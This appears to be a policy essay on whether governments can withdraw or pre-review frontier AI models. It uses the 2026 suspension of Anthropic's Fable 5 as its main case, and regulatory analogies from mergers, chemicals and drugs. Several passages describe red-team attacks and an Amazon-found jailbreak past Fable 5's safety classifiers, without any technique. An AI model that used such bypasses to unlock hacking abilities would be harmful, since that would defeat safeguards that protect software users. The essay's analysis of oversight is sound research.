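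Votes on data centres are more recent and do the industry more harm. At the midterms, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Chow (2026) judged in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that this opposition helped shape key races. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei sees the hostility to data centres largely as an outlet for wider worries about jobs and the economy. People who vote against a data centre can still use ChatGPT. Culpepper and Thelen theorised that consumers shield a company only if they both depend on it and love it, and these results suggest that people often do not love AI.

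Some developers have asked for government powers that a company trying to entrench itself would oppose. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory outside testing of the largest models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of models that posed unacceptable risks. He compares this to how aviation authorities treat aircraft. Such rules could also suit a rich company that already has a large testing staff, and his proposal would apply only above a threshold of computing power. But the government could then block Anthropic's own models too, so self-interest alone doesn't obviously explain his proposal.

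In September 2026 Amodei also wrote that the industry should slow its improvement of frontier models, and Altman agreed, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Yet OpenAI's president, Brockman, helps to fund Leading the Future. He gives as an individual, so his donations do not establish what OpenAI wants. But it is misleading to treat "the AI industry" as a single lobby, because money from people at OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposite sides of the year's most expensive AI race.

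### How AI compares with ride-hailing

AI developers meet several, but not all, of the conditions that Barry and Pollman set out for companies that grow in order to change the law.

| Condition | Ride-hailing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, cheap growth | Yes, though each city needed drivers | Yes, across many countries at once |
| Direct line to users | Through the app, with their location | Through the assistant, but often not to customers of other firms' products |
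| Sympathetic users | Drivers who needed income, riders far from cabs | Small firms and people who rely on an assistant, set against workers who fear for their jobs |
| Cheap local politics | Mostly city and state rules | State rules, but also national security and export controls |
| Existing law to overturn | Taxi licensing and fixed fares | No single law |

The last difference matters most. Unlike Uber, an AI developer can usually release its product legally, so it only needs to prevent strict new rules. The American political system helps by making any law hard to pass. Copyright is the closest thing to an existing obstacle, since developers trained their models on other people's books and articles. These disputes are mostly in the courts, where a product's popularity helps its developer least. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors.

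Users can also switch AI models more easily than a city can replace its ride-hailing fleet. Developers replace each model within months, usually without asking anyone. This makes it hard for a lasting constituency to form around one version. It also means regulators could ask for a safer version before the old one was due to be replaced, an option New York did not have in 2018, when it left 80,000 ride-hailing vehicles on the road.

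### A model, a company or the industry?

Entrenchment seems weakest for a single model. GPT-4o's unusually devoted users were in a dispute with a company that depended on their money, but the model lasted only six months after its first removal. Open-weight models are an exception because nobody can recall the copies. Customers have stronger ties to companies than to single models because people keep their accounts and past conversations with one assistant, staff learn to use it, and agencies sign contracts. Even so, Windsurf's search for other suppliers and the president's order against Anthropic show that customers can leave or be told to leave.

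The industry as a whole has the strongest protection, because the computing agreements, the share prices and Leading the Future's campaign do not depend on any one model's success. An official who orders one developer to fix one model may therefore face less resistance than a legislature that wants every developer to wait before release. This difference no longer holds if every leading model has the same flaw. Switching models would then not fix the problem, and a safety order would threaten all the companies and their investors at once.

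Leading the Future's stated aims include limiting state regulation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) also describes donors who want allies in Congress that favour lighter rules. No comparable evidence shows that a developer released a model early, or set a low price for an assistant, to make it harder for officials to restrict later. That motive remains an inference from the results, and competition for customers would produce the same behaviour.

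## Can a government withdraw a model that people already use?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone within five hours. The government lifted the order 18 days later, and Fable 5 came back the next day. This is the clearest case of a state withdrawing a frontier model from people who were using it, though they had been able to use it for only three days.

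### Before the launch

Anthropic had been dealing with officials over this family of models since April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to 12 American companies through Project Glasswing. The model could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks, and the companies were to repair their systems before criminals had similar tools. The government later approved a list of 111 more organisations, but trust suffered when Anthropic said it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the company off when asked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

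Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, as do the later 5.1 versions. Fable 5 used classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to catch risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. The classifiers passed these requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private groups and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic disclosed in its launch announcement that AISI had made progress towards one in "a brief initial testing window", so the company released the model knowing that a government tester had an unfinished attack.

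Reporting by Axios and Transformer does not establish whether anyone in government asked Anthropic to wait before the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company, who said it had told officials the planned date several times and heard no objection. Anthropic also says officials explicitly approved the release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official's claim that the administration had tried to get the company to "pause releasing" the models, but Axios' fuller account places those efforts on 12 June, after the launch.

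### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised the matter during a call about something else. According to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the administration had asked for feedback on the model. At least five other companies had contacted officials by Friday morning.

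Officials ran Amazon's findings past the NSA and spent hours on Friday pressing Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, a call at 1 pm gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Amodei argued over three calls that the bypass was narrow. (The two sides even dispute whether he was at a wellness retreat when officials first tried to reach him.)

The order arrived at 5:21 pm in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 pm it had blocked all users, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

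### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Officials describe the export controls as a last resort in Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the workaround gave access to Mythos' full hacking abilities. Its sources also say officials had told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of the president's June executive order on AI security.

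Anthropic denies that it refused to fix anything. It says officials gave it only verbal evidence of a minor bypass that exposed nothing unique to Mythos. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Anthropic's later review of the Amazon report. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the task of writing that code to eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight succeeded.

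If that comparison is sound, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but it had some outside support. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

The best argument for the government starts from Anthropic's own judgement that the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if users could easily get round those safeguards, Fable 5 might be as dangerous as Mythos 5. That depends on whether the bypass gave users access to the dangerous abilities, which is disputed. CAISI could have published an assessment, but administration officials had reportedly told it days earlier to stop publishing its evaluations.

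The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

### The security executives and the legal critics

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised a protest letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. More than 40 people had signed it by the evening of Sunday 14 June. By Tuesday it had nearly 150 signatures, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (Stamos and colleagues, 2026) argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could reproduce Amazon's results. It also said that security teams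 need a model that can recognise insecure code, because they have to repair it. Many signatories use AI in their own security work, so they knew the subject but also had something to lose.

Stamos told Axios in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5 could show that a flaw was exploitable, but only the Mythos versions could turn such a demonstration into a fully autonomous attack.

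Other critics objected to the legal basis. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". Congress had not written the export laws for models that the public uses over the internet, and earlier court decisions treat published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic obeyed the order, and the government lifted it without any known court ruling on whether it was lawful.

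Several of these critics wanted the government to have such a power, but under different rules. Transformer accepted that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objected that this decision had no formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic favours such a power but wanted it set out in statute. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, noted that the order gave nobody a way to contest the decision. Froman wrote in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that without legislation, officials will keep resorting to "ad hoc legal contortions".

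### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. On 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The department allowed OpenAI to begin a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on the same day. The controls on both Anthropic models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

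In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported bypass. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". This is surprising for the old safeguards, because their supposed weakness had led to an emergency order.

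Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, assign its own staff to help them, and set aside computing power for their work. It said it would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks.

### Why did the government relent?

The official explanation for Fable 5's return is the new classifier, which fits the sequence of events. Sacks had said that weekend that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return, and it returned after a fix. But the classifier cannot explain why Mythos 5 came back first, since that version has fewer safeguards. For Mythos 5, the government relied on controlling who could use the model.

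Anthropic's promises may have mattered as much as the repair. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited the company with "significant progress" on the risks and with a commitment to work with the government on future releases, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*. Earlier in the dispute, a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be enough if nobody could make the model impossible to jailbreak, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

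Amodei spent the first weekend lobbying by phone but didn't get the order reversed. Bessent and Lutnick later helped settle the dispute, when Anthropic had a fix and a set of commitments to offer. Anthropic also had strong reasons to settle because it was preparing to go public, and Bove notes that the risk of the government switching off its models could complicate the offering. Officials therefore gained leverage from Anthropic's rapid growth, whereas in Uber's case the company did.

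There is less evidence that pressure from customers worked. When Fable 5 became unavailable, developers found that automated jobs had stopped halfway through, and companies rushed to replace it. Yet the controls lasted 16 days after the security executives' letter, and published accounts of the settlement mostly describe talks between Anthropic and officials. Anthropic apologised to its users but does not seem to have organised them to put pressure on the government.

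Officials had their own economic reasons to end the dispute. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned that lasting restrictions would hurt American technology companies (Axios, *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026). The order also clashed with a programme President Trump had created to sell American AI to allies (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

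Rival models weakened the case for the ban, because it did little to stop an attacker who could get the same help elsewhere. They also made the ban easier for customers to bear. At first the administration denied that the rivals were comparable, and an official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. It is not known whether officials later changed their minds.

The ban may also have been temporary from the start. Transformer cites an official who said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. The ban most likely ended with a deal in which Anthropic fixed the reported weakness and offered more access to future models in return for permission to sell this one. Outside pressure may have sped up the deal, but nobody outside the talks can say by how much.

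### What three days of use can show

The case shows that a government can quickly withdraw a closed model if it has power over the developer. But the case is a poor guide to withdrawing a model that people have used for a year. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people", but few of them could have rebuilt their work around it in three days. Opus 4.8 also remained available, and was already answering the requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked.

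Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks were probably unavoidable, and AISI was still working on a broader one than Amazon's, so this was not simply a flaw that rushed testers had missed. The company and the government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing the model. More time for evaluation would have helped mainly if they had used it to settle that question. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how hard it is to find.

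The order also affected people abroad, who have no vote in American elections. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. A government may find it easier to withdraw a product when many of its users live abroad, but those users can look for other suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, argue that the order led foreign governments and businesses to see dependence on American AI as a risk. They also describe the release of China's GLM-5.2 within days as a response to the order. Z.ai could not have trained the model in that time, so the order could have affected only the timing and marketing of the release.

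### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

In Italy, users had more time to form habits. The country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, four months after its public release, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. The authority lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the sudden ban to study how much programmers relied on ChatGPT. They tracked public activity on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and compared the change in Italy with that in other European countries over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any rise or fall that all the countries shared.

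Kreitmeir and Raschky's first results on Italy's ChatGPT ban suggested a sharp but brief disruption. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) covered more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of publishing a new software release fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, over the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Broader measures of output showed no significant change.

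A larger version of the study has replaced that one and reached a different result. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of code, though users in Italy resolved fewer GitHub issues (bug reports and requests).

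Less experienced users (those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later) did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been distracting novices or giving them code with faults they struggled to recognise. Experienced users' output did not change significantly, but they too resolved fewer issues.

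Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. The 2023 study found that searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose on the first working day by 52 points on a 100-point scale and averaged 21 points above the expected level over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entry points to an anonymous network, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

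Programmers also still had GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard. The study therefore measures how a few days without one assistant affected people who were unusually good at replacing it or regaining access. It suggests that ChatGPT was not yet economically entrenched among Italian programmers in 2023. A similar ban would probably be more disruptive now that companies hand whole jobs to AI agents, as the frozen work in June 2026 suggests.

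The two withdrawals also differed in how easily users could get around them. OpenAI kept running ChatGPT outside Italy, so Italians could still reach it with a VPN. Anthropic had turned Fable 5 off for everyone, so a VPN could not restore access. A country without authority over the developer may be able to impose only the kind of ban that users can evade.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

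Neither approach works on an open-weight model, because people keep the copies they have downloaded and can pass them on. The developer can't monitor those copies for misuse, ban the people using them or add a classifier. Even if the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, people with a copy can often reverse that training.

A government gains less by withdrawing a closed model if an open model soon has the same abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated how long open models take to catch up. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. It also had them attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

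| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

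The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind overall, based on the best open model on each kind of test. It had earlier used outside data to estimate a gap of four to eight months in general ability. The cyber estimate may slightly understate what open models can do, because the testers did not try to get the most out of them. The testers also warned that the cyber estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

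The earlier a government withdraws a closed model, the longer it can keep the model's abilities scarce. If open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, withdrawal at launch keeps those abilities scarce for about that long. Withdrawal after three months does so for only one to four months, and after seven months it has no effect on scarcity. Fable 5 was withdrawn after three days, and a permanent ban would have kept its abilities scarce until some time between early October 2026 and early January 2027. This rough calculation assumes that no rival company sells an equally capable closed model, which would end the scarcity sooner.

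The most dangerous skills may stay rare for longer. The Decoder reports that in a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, the Chinese open model Kimi K3 was better at attacking software than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. Withdrawing a model early might also slow down developers who are trying to catch up, since some developers train their models on the answers of better ones.

The value of the extra months depends on what defenders can do with them. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, reports that by late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws found with Mythos Preview in 281 open-source projects, and that only 97 (about 6%) had been patched. Finding flaws was no longer the main difficulty. More time would let maintainers work through the backlog, but the 12 June order also took Mythos 5 away from the people doing the repairs. The partial restoration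 two weeks later was a better way to give defenders time, because it returned the model to selected American defenders while the public version stayed offline.

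## What have notice and waiting periods achieved in other industries?

The US government withdrew Fable 5 three days after its launch. Regulators of mergers, chemicals and medicines try to avoid such withdrawals by examining a deal or product before it goes ahead. They have done this for decades, long enough to show how companies respond to waiting periods and reviewers to deadlines.

### Four designs, and who pays for delay

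A notice rule requires a company to tell an authority what it is about to do. Unless the rule also includes a waiting period, the company can go ahead while officials are still reviewing the notice. Rules with a waiting period differ in what happens if the authority has not acted by the time it ends.

| Design | If the authority has not acted in time | Who bears the cost of a slow authority |
|---|---|---|
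| Notice only | The company goes ahead when it likes | The public |
| Notice with a waiting period | The company may go ahead, but the authority can still challenge it later | The company during the wait, then the public |
| Silence counts as consent | The company has permission, which the authority will find hard to take back | The company during the wait, then the public, probably for longer |
| Approval required | The company keeps waiting | The company, and anyone who would have benefited from its product |

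Real systems can mix these designs. American drug companies need approval, for example, but their regulator has target dates for its decisions, which shifts some of the pressure from the companies to the reviewers.

### Why Congress made merging companies wait

American law has banned mergers that harm competition since 1914, but for decades companies did not have to notify the government before merging. El Paso Natural Gas was the only company supplying gas to California from outside the state when it bought Pacific Northwest Pipeline, which wanted to sell gas there too. The government sued and won in the Supreme Court after seven years, but separating the companies took another ten. Baer (1996), who then ran the competition bureau of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), cited an estimate that El Paso made $10 million for every year it kept Pacific Northwest, so it profited from the delay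 even though it lost the case.

Officials often acted too late in other cases as well. Baer cites a study of 167 merger challenges from 1956 to 1971, in which the government asked only 50 times for a preliminary injunction, which stops companies from combining while a case continues. Congressman Peter Rodino compared separating merged companies to trying to "unscramble an omelet". The government won about 90% of its merger cases in roughly that period, but the economist Kenneth Elzinga judged the remedy unsuccessful or deficient in 90% of the cases he studied. Three of the four remedies he thought had worked involved mergers that the government had stopped before completion.

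The FTC at first required notice of mergers without a waiting period. In 1967 it began to require 60 days' notice in a few industries, and in 1969 it extended the requirement to large mergers generally. According to an FTC history of the law, companies did not have to wait before closing their deals. Baer writes that officials who learned of a deal still struggled to prepare a case, because the companies had no reason to hand over documents quickly and good reason to close the deal. The agency dropped the 60-day requirement in 1974.

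Two years later Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. Companies planning a deal above a certain size ($126.4 million in 2025) must notify both the FTC and the Justice Department and then usually wait 30 days. If the agency handling the deal wants more information, it issues a "second request" for documents and data, and the companies must wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied. They may then close the deal unless the agency persuades a court to stop them. Companies that break the rules face penalties of up to $53,088 a day.

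The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* records 2,006 reported deals and 41 second requests, or about 2% of eligible deals. The two agencies took action against 18 deals, including two that companies had not reported under the Act. Most companies therefore waited a month at most, and the agencies could concentrate on a few dozen cases.

The second request also gives companies a reason to respond quickly, since the final 30 days do not begin until they have supplied the information. Baer wrote that companies cooperated as a result, which they rarely did once a deal had closed. He described a 1995 case similar to El Paso's. The gas company Questar wanted to buy half of a pipeline that threatened its monopoly in Salt Lake City, but the FTC decided to go to court, and the companies abandoned the deal within months. However, Baer was defending his own agency's programme.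 The 1976 law also gave officials both time and new powers to demand information, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the wait alone.

### What happened when smaller deals became exempt

Better evidence comes from 2001, when Congress raised the minimum deal size that required notice from $10–15 million to $50 million. The rules on which mergers were illegal stayed the same, but companies no longer had to report many of their deals. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compares the newly exempt deals with larger ones that needed notice both before and after the change, using the same difference-in-differences method as the study of Italy's ChatGPT ban. It also compares mergers between competitors with other mergers, which are less likely to harm competition.

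Mergers between competitors rose sharply among the newly exempt deals, while investigations of such deals fell almost to zero. The paper's *Online Appendix* (Wollmann, 2018) estimates about 324 extra mergers a year between competitors. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) puts the output involved at more than $50 billion over ten years. Companies had apparently been avoiding deals they expected officials to challenge. If so, a count of blocked mergers greatly understates what the notice rule had achieved.

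Companies also became more secretive. Wollmann found in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that by 2011, deals with undisclosed prices had risen nearly 50% relative to deals with published prices. A company that doesn't have to report a merger has a reason to keep it quiet, because officials can still challenge the merger if they find out.

The 2019 study counted mergers but did not measure their effects on customers, as Stapp (2019) pointed out in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*. Wollmann has since measured those effects in one industry, kidney dialysis. *How to Get Away with Merger* tracks about 4,000 changes of ownership at American dialysis clinics from 1996 to 2017, around half of them exempt from notice. When a reportable purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC made the buyer give up the clinic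 in up to 90% of cases. It almost never did so for exempt purchases, even those that created a monopoly.

After exempt purchases that left patients with much less choice, survival rates fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and hospitalisation rates rose by 4 points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger would have brought about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million, though he leaves out the companies' own costs. That ratio may not hold elsewhere, because the government sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete on quality and patients can die when competition falls. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, a study of the same 2001 change, also found that its effects differed sharply between service industries and goods-producing ones.

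### Chemicals and the meaning of silence

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The agency can extend its review to 180 days. Under the original law, a company could begin production if the EPA did nothing in that time.

When the EPA did not object to a chemical, it may have thought the chemical was safe, or it may not have known enough to object. Companies did not have to test a chemical before giving notice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data. EPA scientists often had to predict a chemical's effects from those of similar substances. The agency could demand tests, but it usually had to show first that the chemical might be dangerous,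 which was difficult without test results.

About 62,000 chemicals already in use stayed on the market without any such review. To restrict one of them, the EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and then choose the least burdensome remedy. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, but a federal appeals court threw out most of it in 1991. These rules gave manufacturers a reason to keep using an old chemical even if a new one might be safer.

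Until 2016, a company could start producing a new chemical if the EPA didn't act within the review period. Congress then required the EPA to find, before production starts, either that the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk or that it needs restrictions or more information. The change took effect at once and covered chemicals already under review. The backlog rose from about 300 cases to more than 600 by January 2017. In 2023 the GAO reported that the EPA had finished fewer than one in ten reviews within 90 days since 2017. If the agency is late, the company gets its fee back but still can't begin production.

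The 2016 law therefore shifted the burden of delay from the public to manufacturers, including those with safer substitutes to sell. Reviews had been faster before partly because chemicals could go through without a finding, so the delays do not show that requiring one was a mistake. But Congress gave the EPA many more decisions to make before the agency had the staff and systems to make them on time. It is difficult to judge whether the slower reviews caught more of the dangerous chemicals, because some harms take decades to appear.

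### What deadlines did to drug reviewers

The FDA, the agency that reviewed Juul's e-cigarettes, must also approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. By the early 1990s, patients' groups and drug companies were complaining that approval took too long. Under a law passed in 1992, companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and the FDA promises to decide most applications by a target date. By 2008 the target was ten months for most drugs and six for those that met an urgent need. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

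In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved just before a target date later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. One such drug was the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

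The FDA said it could not reproduce these figures, and it found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the agency's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. The risk was still three times as high near a deadline, down from nearly five times in the original study. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a handful would noticeably change the result.

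FDA officials also disputed the explanation. Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, said it would not approve a drug that was not ready and could always refuse one whose safety was in doubt (CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*). Her colleague Douglas Throckmorton said the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*). The corrected study counted only 28% of drugs as approved that close to the deadline, so the two sides may have classified approvals differently.

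A longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems afterwards. It also examined the FDA's advisory committees for possible causes. Reviewers may have had too little time at the end, when they settle the warnings on a drug's label and decide how doctors should manage its risks. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, challenged this analysis too.

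Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) separately found a similar pattern around dates that no law had set. They report that about 20% of drug approvals come in surges before the December holidays, and that these drugs have more adverse effects. They think reviewers rush to finish pending work. They suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or reviewing some drugs from busy periods again before they go on sale (Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*).

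None of these studies assigned deadlines at random, so drugs decided on just before a deadline may have differed in other ways. But deadlines plausibly lead to worse decisions, because a missed date is obvious immediately, whereas the harm from a poor decision may take years to emerge and be hard to trace back. Deadlines may still have done more good than harm overall, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, because patients got useful medicines sooner.

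Reviewers can avoid some of the harm if they can postpone a decision. The FDA now has a programme that promises much faster decisions on favoured drugs, in as little as a month. In January 2026 Reuters reported that FDA scientists had delayed two of these reviews over safety and other concerns, one by two weeks and the other by more than a month. A patient had died while taking one of the drugs.

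### Libra, a product stopped before it had users

In June 2019 Facebook and 27 partners announced a digital currency called Libra, planned for launch in 2020. Facebook had more than two billion users, so the currency could have spread worldwide quickly. Central bankers and finance ministers worried about money laundering, privacy and the effect on national currencies. In July Jerome Powell, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, said the project could not go ahead until Facebook had dealt with such concerns. Facebook promised Congress that it would not offer Libra without the appropriate approvals.

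Facebook had in effect accepted a waiting period with no end date. France's finance minister said in September that he would not allow Libra's development in Europe. In October two US senators warned the payments companies Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that joining could bring closer scrutiny of their other business, and all three left within days. The remaining partners replaced the original design with coins tied to single currencies and renamed the project Diem. They sold its assets in early 2022 without launching a coin. Diem's chief executive, Stuart Levey, said talks with federal regulators had made clear that the project could not move ahead.

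Officials found Libra easier to stop because nobody depended on it yet. Tether, a digital coin meant to hold its value against the dollar, already had users in 2019 and kept growing. In 2025 Congress passed a law to license such coins instead of banning them. But Tether was much smaller than Libra might have become, so officials also had less reason to act quickly.

Libra also faced other problems, because Facebook was still in disgrace over its handling of users' data and Libra's partners had profitable businesses to protect. David Marcus, who led the project at Facebook, later said that no legal or regulatory objections remained by the end and that politicians killed it by intimidating banks. If he is right, early notice gave opponents time to stop a product that met the rules, and any company that announces its plans early runs the same risk.

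### Which lessons carry over to AI?

The FTC's experience with notice alone applies most directly. A developer that has told AISI about a model but can still release it has much the same incentive as the merging companies of the 1960s. A waiting period would remove that incentive, but only if it starts once evaluators have a working model and the information they need. If it started with a letter announcing the model, the developer could use up most of the period before giving anyone access.

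Wollmann's results suggest that exemptions are risky. A rule for AI models might cover only those trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which would spare small companies. Developers would then have a reason to stay just below the limit or to present a significant change as a minor update. They would find this harder than merging companies did, because building a frontier model usually takes a great deal of computing power. But a limit that is sensible one year could miss dangerous models the next, as developers learn to build more capable models with the same computing power.

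A waiting period is also less useful for a closed AI model than for a merger, because the developer can withdraw the model quickly. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off in five hours, whereas El Paso kept Pacific Northwest for 17 years. An open-weight release is harder to reverse, as is a merger or the spread of a chemical through soil and water.

AI models also come out much faster than the products these systems were built for. A 90-day review like the EPA's would have been longer than the gaps between Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If reviews overlapped, each model would arrive three months late but the pace of releases would stay the same. An authority with too few reviewers for that can build up a backlog, as the EPA did. Leaving existing closed models unreviewed is less serious, though, because they are replaced quickly, whereas most of the 62,000 old chemicals had no replacement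 on the way.

The unsettled state of AI testing counts most heavily against requiring approval. Merger officials can calculate how concentrated a market would become and draw on decades of court decisions, and drug companies run clinical trials to show whether a medicine works. AI evaluators have no comparable standard, as the dispute over Fable 5's jailbreak showed. If the law required officials to find that a model was safe, they might never be able to do so honestly, since AISI says the science cannot yet support that assurance. They would have to hold back nearly every model or sign findings they could not justify.

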